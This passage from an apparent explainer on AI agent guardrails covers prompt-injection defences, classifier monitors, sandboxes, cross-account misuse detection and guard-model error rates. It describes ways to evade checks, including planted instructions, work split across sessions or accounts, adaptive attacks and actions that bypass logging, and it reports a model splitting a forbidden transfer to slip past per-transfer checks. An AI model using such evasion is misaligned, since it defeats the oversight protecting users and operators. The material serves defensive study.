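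One version of the bank blocked forbidden transfers, and the other recorded them but let them through. For the arithmetic requests, Yu and colleagues report that Llama attempted a violation in 82% of runs and that a violation took effect in 41%. The figures cover 100 runs, apparently 50 with each version. The gap probably arose only because one version blocked every forbidden transfer, not because the model stopped itself. An operator who counted only completed transfers would have missed half of the attempted violations and might discover them only after someone loosened the block.

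Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a current model would break a stated limit. In one example from the study, one of the two models refused to move $2,000 when it had no tools. With tools and no block, it made two transfers of $1,000. A check that looked at each transfer separately would have passed both.

### Checks around the loop

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode that replaces most requests for the user's approval with automatic checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes these checks in enough detail to follow a tool call from start to finish.

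Before a tool call runs, fixed rules check which tool the model has chosen. The rules allow read-only tools, such as file search. They also allow edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them afterwards. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier.

The classifier then has to check the command's arguments, because the same command can delete a scratch folder or a production database. Anthropic instructs it to judge an action's real effect, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does.

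After the tool runs, a probe scans the result for planted instructions before the agent reads it. If the probe finds any, the agent still gets the text, but with a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request.

Some harm shows up only in the sequence of calls. Reading a private file is normal, and so is sending an email, but an agent that does the first and then the second may be leaking the file. A guardrail can keep a running total of transfers or compare the order of calls with an approved order. Looking at more than one call also helps because small errors can build up over many steps.

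When one agent gives work to another, auto mode's classifier also checks the task at the handover and reviews the second agent's actions before its results go back to the first. It does this because the second agent treats the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so a task the user never asked for would look authorised.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. Without such a limit, an agent could keep trying variations until the classifier allowed one.

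### Fixed rules

The simplest action check is a rule about a tool and its arguments, such as "send email only to addresses in the company's contact list". It gives the same result every time, and nothing written in an email can create an exception.

*NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policies into rules of this kind. It tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading material that contains planted attacks. On the banking tasks, attacks succeeded against the two undefended models 46.5% and 44.1% of the time. With the rules in place, none of the attacks the benchmark counted caused a harmful call to run.

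That zero leaves out some harm. In the banking tests, planted text diverted payments to the user's existing payees, and the benchmark didn't count this as an attack. In a travel test, one agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request. The written policy didn't forbid this, so the rules allowed it.

Stricter rules can stop more attacks, but they can also prevent an agent from doing most of its harmless work. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses rules verified with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Such a proof can show that software enforces a rule correctly, but not that the rule is sensible. Across six areas of work, the success rate of direct attacks, those placed in the user's own input, fell from 59.9% to 2.5%, while the agents' success rate on harmless tasks fell from 60.2% to 24.3%. In travel, finance and law, no direct attacks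 or harmless tasks succeeded.

Rules on tool calls also don't block harm that an agent can cause without calling a tool. Attacks meant to make the agent misstate a bill or invent a company policy still succeeded 30.2% of the time, down from 41.0%.

### Permissions for one user and one task

Permissions limit what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do, so they determine how much damage a guardrail's mistake can do.

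Kim and colleagues distinguish three kinds of identity that an agent can act under. If the email assistant uses the clerk's identity, it can do whatever the clerk can. If it has its own identity, it can have fewer rights, and the logs show which actions were the assistant's. The narrowest option is an identity created for one task, which might allow the assistant to read today's inbox for ten minutes and do nothing else. This provides a record of what the user has authorised, which training cannot provide.

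Google lets the agent in its Chrome browser interact only with websites relevant to the task. Deciding which websites are relevant is difficult. A language model can decide before the agent has read anything a stranger wrote, but it can still get the permissions wrong.

Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents. All six had activity monitoring and at least partial checks on output, but only OpenAI's Codex had access control. None managed separate identities for agents or tracked where data came from.

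### Learning the rules from harmless runs

Writing rules for every tool is slow, and people leave things out. *AGENTGUARDIAN* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes software that derives the rules from examples. The agent runs for a trial period on harmless tasks while the software records its tool calls. The software groups similar calls and turns each group into a text pattern for the inputs and a range for numbers such as the time of day. It also stores the order in which the agent called its tools. After the trial, a call may run only if it follows an order seen in the trial and matches the limits of at least one group.

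In one example, a learned rule lets a research agent read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, and only after it has listed the folder's contents. Abaev and colleagues say the rule also restricts the agent to text files in two folders, but the last alternative in the pattern they print accepts any text file whose path has no spaces. Gaps like this are a reason for someone to read learned rules before relying on them.

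AgentGuardian learned its rules from 60 harmless runs each of a research assistant and an IT support agent. In tests, it caught 18 of 20 violations and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 harmless runs. It also flagged another six harmless runs that failed because the underlying model, GPT-4.1, made up file names or proposed irrelevant tools. Twenty violations are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and some were easy to spot, such as a badly formed email address. The method also assumes that nobody attacks the agent while AgentGuardian is learning the rules. Otherwise, the rules could end up allowing the attack.

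### A second model that knows the goal

A language model can judge whether an agent's actions relate to what the user asked for, which is hard to express as a rule. Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit, which also scans code, includes a check for this called AlignmentCheck. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, the check compares the agent's whole record of reasoning and actions with the user's stated objective.

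Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes an AI travel agent that reads a review page containing hidden instructions. A small classifier, PromptGuard, scans the page first, and LlamaFirewall drops the page if the text looks like an attack. If PromptGuard misses it, the agent may start summarising the user's chat history to send to a stranger. AlignmentCheck should then stop the agent before it sends any request, because planning a beach holiday doesn't require sharing the user's chat history.

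*Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that LlamaFirewall cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7% in tests with ten models. It also reports that AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks in Meta's private test data and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, called AlignmentCheck "still experimental", although Meta was already using the toolkit as a whole in production.

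Developers disagree about what the second model should read. AlignmentCheck reads the agent's reasoning, which can reveal a change of goal early. Anthropic shows its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Otherwise, the agent could persuade the classifier with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier", and tool results could expose it to instructions planted in a web page. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's own words and the tool results made the classifier miss more actions the user hadn't authorised. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Chrome's agent also has a second model that can veto actions, and Google Cloud says this model analyses only the metadata of a proposed action.

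Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that is set to block uncertain cases. The second is a slower check that reviews what the first one flags and writes out its reasoning.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
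| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the harmful actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

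Other judging models interfere much more with the agent's work. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested one called AgentWatcher on 200 inputs. Attack success fell from 16% to 0%, but the share of tasks the agent completed usefully also fell, from 60% to 28%. In a separate test, when outside text conflicted with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged all 24 unauthorised actions but also all 24 authorised ones. Against such a guardrail, an attacker may not be able to steal anything but could still stop the agent from working.

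### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

A model that judges an agent's actions has to detect an attack in order to stop it. In CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, the agent instead commits to its actions before it reads any text from untrusted sources.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program. For the clerk's request, a simplified version might be:

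```
emails  = read_inbox(date="today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", emails)
show_user(summary)
```

Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the emails and stores them under the name `emails`, but the planning model never reads them. A second, quarantined model reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't act on an instruction it finds. The summary goes back into the program as data. If the planner wrote a program with branches, the emails might affect which branch runs, but they can't add a step.

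This alone doesn't protect the values that go into each step. If a program looks up an address in an email and sends a file there, whoever wrote the email chooses the recipient. CaMeL therefore labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these labels as recording where a value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. For example, a policy might block an email that would send a private file to anyone not permitted to read it.

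*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models a planner of this kind and proves that changing data labelled untrusted can't change any value labelled trusted. The proof depends on the labels being right. It also doesn't guarantee that what the quarantined model writes is true, so a planted email can still put a false statement in the clerk's summary.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the applicant database led the last agent to email the data to an outsider as well. The first two agents had handled the database text as untrusted, but the last one received it inside a request from another agent and so treated it as coming from its user. Their fix sends instructions and untrusted data between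 agents through separate channels.

| Protection for a system of several agents | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate channels between agents | 0.0% |

These tests used no label policies, so the improvement came only from keeping untrusted text out of the plans. The repaired design completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models. CaMeL suits jobs whose steps the planner can write in advance, but it is much less suited to requests like "read this and do whatever it says", where the user wants the text to determine the actions.

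### Judgements and hard limits

PromptGuard, AlignmentCheck and Anthropic's classifier all make judgements that can be wrong, whereas a missing permission blocks an action without relying on a judgement. If the email assistant has no credential that can send mail, it can't send any, whatever it is told, unless it finds another credential or a fault in the software. People can still set permissions too widely, but an attacker can't widen them by rewording an attack.

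A sandbox strictly limits where an agent's actions can take effect. An agent that runs code in a sandbox without network access can delete everything inside it and still not reach the company's database. But the sandbox doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones inside it. Anthropic also finds sandboxes laborious to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access weakens the isolation.

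Product names can blur the distinction. Claude Code has "hard denies", a category of actions that its classifier should never approve, including sending secrets outside the company. The user can't override these blocks without leaving auto mode. But a hard deny still depends on the classifier's judgement that an action belongs in the category.

Human approval also relies on judgement, which is often poor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. To test how carefully people read them, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

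Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and testers with nothing of their own at risk may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live system. These caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily, and that decline fits the decision fatigue that Kim and colleagues warn about. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Many of those rejections were probably about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people pay more attention to occasional large questions than to constant small ones. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

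### What would happen to the invoices

Suppose the clerk's assistant has read the stranger's message and the model would follow it. Each mechanism has access to different information.

| Mechanism | What it checks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The finished summary | Passes it, and the invoices have already gone |
| Scan of tool results | The text of the stranger's email | Drops it or adds a warning if it resembles an attack, but may miss a polite business request |
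| Fixed rule | The forwarding tool and the recipient's address | Blocks the call if the rule allows only known contacts |
| Task permission | What the assistant may do for this task | The call fails, because a summary needs no right to send |
| Second model | The clerk's request and the proposed call | Should block it, because forwarding isn't part of summarising |
| CaMeL | The program written before the email was opened | The program has no forwarding step, so nothing is sent |
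| AgentGuardian | The order of calls and the form of the address | Blocks the call if forwarding never followed reading in the trial |
| Sandbox | Which systems the assistant can reach | Lets the call through if it can reach the mail service |
| Human approval | A request to forward files to an address | Depends on whether the clerk reads it |

The task permission and CaMeL are the most dependable here because neither has to recognise the email as an attack. They work so well because the clerk's request doesn't require sending anything.

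A small change to the request makes the problem much harder. Suppose the clerk writes, "Send this month's invoices to our accountant, at the address in her latest email," and the stranger's message convincingly imitates one from the accountant. The task then requires permission to send. CaMeL's program contains a forwarding step, and the action passes the second model's check against the goal. AgentGuardian may have recorded the same sequence many times.

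The contact list can still stop the invoices if it doesn't include the new address. A CaMeL policy can also stop them by letting only the retailer and the accountant's recorded address read them. Both would also block them if the accountant really had changed her address, so a person should then decide whether to send them. The approval request would need to show the clerk that the address is new and came from an email, which "Allow forward_email?" alone would not do.

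### Actions that never reach a check

All of this assumes that the action passes through the guardrail. In November 2026, Toyoda and colleagues used guardscope to test that assumption. They set up eight arrangements of controls, ranging from none to a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system. They replayed the same 15 actions on each, without a language model, so every run was identical. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. They compared its record with the control's log to tell whether the control had checked an action, something else had prevented it, or the action had run unchecked.

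One arrangement combined permission checks in the program that runs the agent with a gateway in front of its tools. Together they checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections directly, took effect without any policy check. The gateway gave the operator more information about some of the tool calls but didn't cover any actions that the permission checks missed.

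The kernel control that Toyoda and colleagues tested, ActPlane, checked seven of the eight actions that the other arrangement missed, but none of the seven tool calls that the other arrangement checked. Using both should therefore have covered 14 of the 15, although they didn't run that combination. The two also provide different information. A kernel control can detect that a program opened a file or contacted an address, but not which tool call was responsible or what the data contained.

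Toyoda and colleagues chose the mix of 15 actions, which covers only four of the 15 routes they identified, so "eight out of 15" isn't an estimate of how often real agents escape their checks. A control may also check an action and wrongly allow it. The results do show that an agent's code can do things that never appear in the operator's log, even if the log includes every approved tool call.

Restricting an agent's environment can stop actions that no guardrail checks. In another setup, the team blocked all direct network connections. The two actions that tried to open one failed, even though no guardrail had evaluated them.

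## How platforms detect misuse across accounts and over time

A fraudster can get past text filters and single-session guardrails by dividing the work among several accounts. The fraudster might use one account to request a payment reminder in the style of a bank, a second to request a login page, and a third to request a bulk email program. A marketing agency might request all three, so a classifier that blocked such requests would usually be wrong.

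Even a long conversation may reveal little sign of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people on these apps and chatted with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and nothing in a conversation showed that the user was paying to talk to someone who didn't exist.

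Dividing up the work can also make safety training less effective. When an Iranian group asked for help with malware and phishing pages, Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently once the group broke the job into small web-development tasks.

### What the platform's records make possible

The company that runs the platform can keep and compare records. Anthropic looks for irregular activity in account data to find accounts in the same reseller network. It then tries to trace them to one organisation so it can ban them all at once.

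Delayed checks can also be more thorough. A check that runs overnight can use a larger model than a live classifier and analyze weeks of conversations together.

Weak evidence of misuse becomes much stronger when it accumulates over many sessions. Suppose one account in 10,000 is working on something harmful, and a warning sign appears in 30% of a harmful account's sessions but only 3% of other accounts' sessions. After one session with the warning sign, the chance that the account is harmful is still only about 0.1%. After four such sessions, it is about 50%, provided the signs are independent. They often aren't, because a harmless virologist may trigger a biology warning every working day. So a person usually needs to review the case before the company bans anyone.

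Investigators can then suspend accounts, warn other companies and the authorities, and use what they learn to improve the live checks. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and investigators identified them. It used the results to update its classifiers and extend its probes.

Delayed monitoring comes too late to stop a reply, so it works much better against misuse that lasts for weeks than against a single dangerous answer.

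### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The activity included cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (secretly using Claude's output to train a rival model). The people involved used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Except in one distillation case, they did not use Anthropic's more capable Fable and Mythos models. Stronger safeguards may explain this, but Fable 5 also seems to have been available only from June.

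In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, which led to an investigation. The application was for research on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, and the research aimed to change how well the virus spreads and evades immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute.

The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, so a company that relied on filtering alone might have stopped there. Anthropic's investigators kept looking and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a service that retained no data, which hid what its users were asking. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and governments, but the operator returned within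 days. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

In another case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members concealed the purpose and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. The safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development and banned its accounts. By then, the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that it could keep using without Claude.

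Investigations can also start outside the company. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

These cases don't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says they "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The report doesn't give the number of accounts or conversations Anthropic checked, and it leaves out any misuse Anthropic missed. If next year's report has twice as many weapons cases, the cause could be more misuse, better detection or a different selection of cases.

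### Projects that use several companies' models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, is also a selection of cases, mostly scams and covert influence operations. According to the company's summary, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the people behind such activity typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models at different stages.

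Anthropic also found projects that used several companies' models. The dating-app studio used another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. The chikungunya platform's developer programmed it to use more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse. Each AI company can monitor only the part of such a project that uses its own models. Sharing findings helps fill the gaps, but companies usually do this after one of them has found misuse.

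### Looser safeguards for vetted users

Monitoring may show what someone is working on without showing why. In two of Anthropic's five biology cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, which could lead to medicines or poisons. The classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such areas, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access. Under trusted access, a company checks who its users are and gives approved ones looser safeguards than the public gets.

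OpenAI launched a scheme of this kind for cyber defence in February 2026 and now offers it to companies under the name Daybreak. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that individuals can verify their identity, companies can apply for a whole team, and users who provide more proof that they are defenders can request further access. According to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, members must also provide information about their professional use.

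Approved users get help that the ordinary safeguards might block. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* describes a more permissive model that can, for example, analyse a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still forbids data theft, malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. OpenAI also keeps its existing cyber safeguards in the scheme and may restrict some capabilities for customers whose use it can't monitor.

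With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI introduced a special access programme for vetted life-science organisations. Anthropic also uses trusted access for Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of the cyber and biology safeguards on the public version, Fable 5.

Vetting has its own weaknesses. The people behind the chikungunya application were probably real scientists at real institutions, so they might well have passed an identity check. Criminals can also steal an approved user's access. Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes, and that one hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen access keys. Activity on a stolen key appears to come from its owner, so the company may notice the theft only if the account starts behaving differently.

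### Customers who want nothing kept

Comparing conversations over time requires storing them, and many business customers, such as law firms with privileged documents and drug companies with confidential safety reports, don't want their AI supplier to do that. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers may also have to notify their own clients and change contracts whenever another company starts storing their data.

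AI companies offer zero data retention. In Anthropic's older version, the company doesn't store prompts or replies after it sends the reply, according to its *API and data retention*. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it may keep a flagged session for up to two years, according to its *Zero data retention*. But it can't go back and compare the ordinary-looking conversations, which are the ones that matter when someone has split a harmful project into parts.

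On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that nobody at the company can read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

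CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that businesses objected despite those protections, and Anthropic changed course in September. It announced a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until the system was ready. By Anthropic's own argument, this interim arrangement left a gap, because checks on single requests miss the most sophisticated misuse. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June rule still applied to non-enterprise subscribers.

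### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November 2026. The customer's prompts and Claude's replies go into storage that the customer controls, such as an Amazon or Google cloud account. The customer encrypts them with its own keys and decides who on its staff may read them. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or activity that suggests stolen credentials.

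When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that these cases contain no prompts or replies, and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the conversations. The customer's team has to look up the relevant records and decide whether an employee is misusing Claude, someone has stolen a key, or an agent has gone beyond its instructions. In some deployments, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring instead of Anthropic, and all the data stays in that company's cloud.

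| Arrangement | Who stores ordinary conversations | Automated checks | Who can review flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older zero retention | Nobody | Each request separately | Anthropic, if it keeps a flagged session |
| 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Across requests | Approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Across requests | The customer's own staff |

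Customers quoted in the announcement mostly welcome control of their logs. Pogorelec also quotes Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, who considers this balance between data control and safety critical to wider adoption of advanced AI. These comments show that the design suits some large companies, but not how much misuse it catches, and Anthropic's announcement includes no detection rate.

Under the new system, regulated companies must now staff the alert queue themselves, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers. The Stack notes that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. A company that objects to any stored copy of its conversations, or to any automated reading of them,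 will not find the new system much better than the old rule.

Misuse is harder to address when the customer itself is responsible. Alerting a bank makes sense if one of its employees is responsible for the misuse, but alerting the operator of the chikungunya platform would only warn the operator that it had been detected. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, which should exclude some bad customers, but only those it recognises in advance.

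OpenAI's similar system, Private Safety Processing, may deal with this better. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced it in August, and OpenAI requires customers who use it to provide their own storage. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. That could let OpenAI act against a customer that ignored its own alerts, although OpenAI would have much less evidence than a full record of the conversations would provide.

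## How often guardrails fail, in ordinary use and under attack

When a monitoring system flags a conversation, someone has to check whether the flag is right. Flags are often wrong, even if the classifier is very good, because harmful requests are rare.

Suppose a platform handles 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its guardrail catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

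| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| All requests | 10,949 | 9,989,051 | 10,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,949 flags are right, which is under 9%. In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the guardrail catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

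share of flags that are right = *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

A better detection rate would hardly help, since even if the guardrail caught all 1,000 harmful requests, only 9.1% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 950 but wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless requests, 49% of its flags would be right. This is why developers work so hard to reduce false positive rates that already look negligible. Anthropic's second-generation classifiers refused 0.05% of traffic, which would be 5,000 requests on this platform. At least 4,000 of those would be harmless, since only 1,000 requests are harmful.

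A share of 9% is good enough for the first stage of a cascade, but not for banning users.

### Errors that add up over a long task

An agent may take 100 steps to finish a task, and a guardrail that checks every step has 100 chances to interrupt it. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With a false positive rate of 0.5% per step, this comes to 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39% of harmless tasks.

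| False positive rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

When agents take on tasks ten times as long, their guardrails' false positive rate must fall to roughly a tenth of what it was to keep the share of interrupted tasks the same.

Anthropic measured a 0.4% false-alarm rate for Claude Code's auto mode. At that rate, about a third of 100-step tasks would have at least one false alarm if errors were independent, though a block in auto mode doesn't have to end the task. Errors probably cluster, because a guardrail that blocks a harmless command once is likely to block it again. Fewer tasks would then be affected, but those tasks would be stopped repeatedly.

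The same arithmetic helps attackers who can keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, estimates the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt at getting help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it put this at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 51% and 95%. Real attempts aren't independent, though. Someone who repeats a failed approach will mostly fail again, and the model's provider may close the account, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

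### Eighteen guard models on one test

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error for 18 guard models that anyone can download. They used 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, taking the harmful ones from a safety benchmark that includes ten attack techniques and the harmless ones from a collection of real conversations. Two small reasoning models answered the prompts, as did copies of those models altered so that they no longer refused.

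This produced 5,000 usable examples, each with a prompt, the model's reasoning and its final answer. Three larger models voted on whether each part was safe, and people settled the cases where the models gave no usable evidence. The reasoning needs its own label because a model may work through harmful details and then refuse.

The table gives the range of F1 scores and the error rates of the guard that best balanced the two kinds of error.

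| Text checked | Lowest F1 | Average F1 | Highest F1 | Best-balanced guard | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 39.9 | 75.8 | 91.2 | PolyGuard-8B | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning | 24.3 | 66.3 | 84.3 | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Answers | 34.7 | 70.5 | 86.1 | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.6% | 14.8% |

Other guards did much worse. The first Llama Guard had the lowest score on prompts, 39.9. Its errors were mainly misses, which implies that it missed at least 60% of the harmful prompts. Google's ShieldGemma-2B erred mostly by flagging harmless prompts, and its score of 49.4 implies that it flagged more than half of them. Llama Guard 2 also blocked too much, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and the guards from NVIDIA and OpenAI tended to let harmful content through. Newer versions aren't always better. Llama Guard 4 scored 66.5 on prompts, below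 the 73.1 of the smaller Llama Guard 3-8B.

Even PolyGuard-8B's false positive rate of 9.1% would be too high for automatic blocking on a large platform. It would flag about 910,000 of the 10 million requests in the example above. An operator might lower the rate by adjusting the guard or adding a second check. The large developers' private classifiers, which *TRACE* didn't test, raise far fewer false alarms, but they cover a much narrower range of harm.

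A person reviewing those flags would want to know which words caused them. Only three families of guards explained their decisions, and even the best guard's explanations scored under 15 out of 100 for overlap with the passages that the voting models had picked out as evidence. That score is probably too harsh, because it counts shared words and so penalises explanations that paraphrase the evidence. But in one case that Wu and colleagues examined, a guard correctly labelled a text unsafe while its explanation pointed to the wrong content, which could easily mislead a reviewer.

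The averages also hide a serious weakness to one of the ten attack techniques, which cut YuFeng-XGuard-8B's score on reasoning from 84.3 to 38.9 and PolyGuard-8B's from 82.6 to 15.3. An attacker who discovered this would use that technique every time, and the guard's average over all ten would no longer matter.

### Why a fixed set of attacks is a weak test

Suppose a vendor tests a guardrail on 1,000 recorded attacks and reports that it stopped 99%. Ten attacks still got through, and a real attacker needs only one of them, or a similar one, which they can then reuse.

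*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most tests of defences against prompt injection use fixed sets of attacks. These recorded attacks can't adapt as a live attacker would. A vendor can also train its guardrail on examples that resemble the test set, which raises the score without necessarily making the guardrail harder to beat.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed attacks with attacks that adapted to the defence. They tested seven published defences, including a model trained to ignore injected instructions and filters such as Meta's PromptGuard, and recorded the success rate of the most effective attack on each. With a small Qwen model as the agent, this rate averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1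 percentage points. With a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 points.

But the comparison exaggerates the effect of adapting. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks, which required far more resources, on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable. Some of the rise must come from that choice. Still, adaptive attacks succeeded up to half the time against several defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks.

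Other researchers have found higher failure rates. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a study in which adaptive attacks beat all eight published defences tested against prompt injection, succeeding more than half the time. It also cites work on jailbreaks in which attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against twelve published defences. It argues that a detector that does 10% better on a fixed test is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. The defences that last tend to use information that an attacker can't easily change, such as where text came from, which CaMeL's labels record.

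He and colleagues took a similar approach with their own defence. They trained an agent's model to check that each action follows from the user's request, which the attacker doesn't control. Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded 2.9% of the time on average against one model and 3.8% against another, and no kind succeeded more than 10% of the time. Because the researchers trained the agent itself, the results support better safety training rather than guardrails. The researchers also chose the attacks themselves, and outsiders may find stronger ones.

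One guardrail withstood a persistent attacker in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, which tested nine arrangements of defences with more than 20,000 attacks. The attacker was an AI that tried to extract secrets from a model and revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each reply before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter's task was fairly easy because the operator knows the secrets and can list them, whereas nobody can list every answer that would help someone make a nerve agent.

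### How much effort a break-in takes

If most safeguards fail eventually, it is most useful to measure how long they last. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that its experts found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

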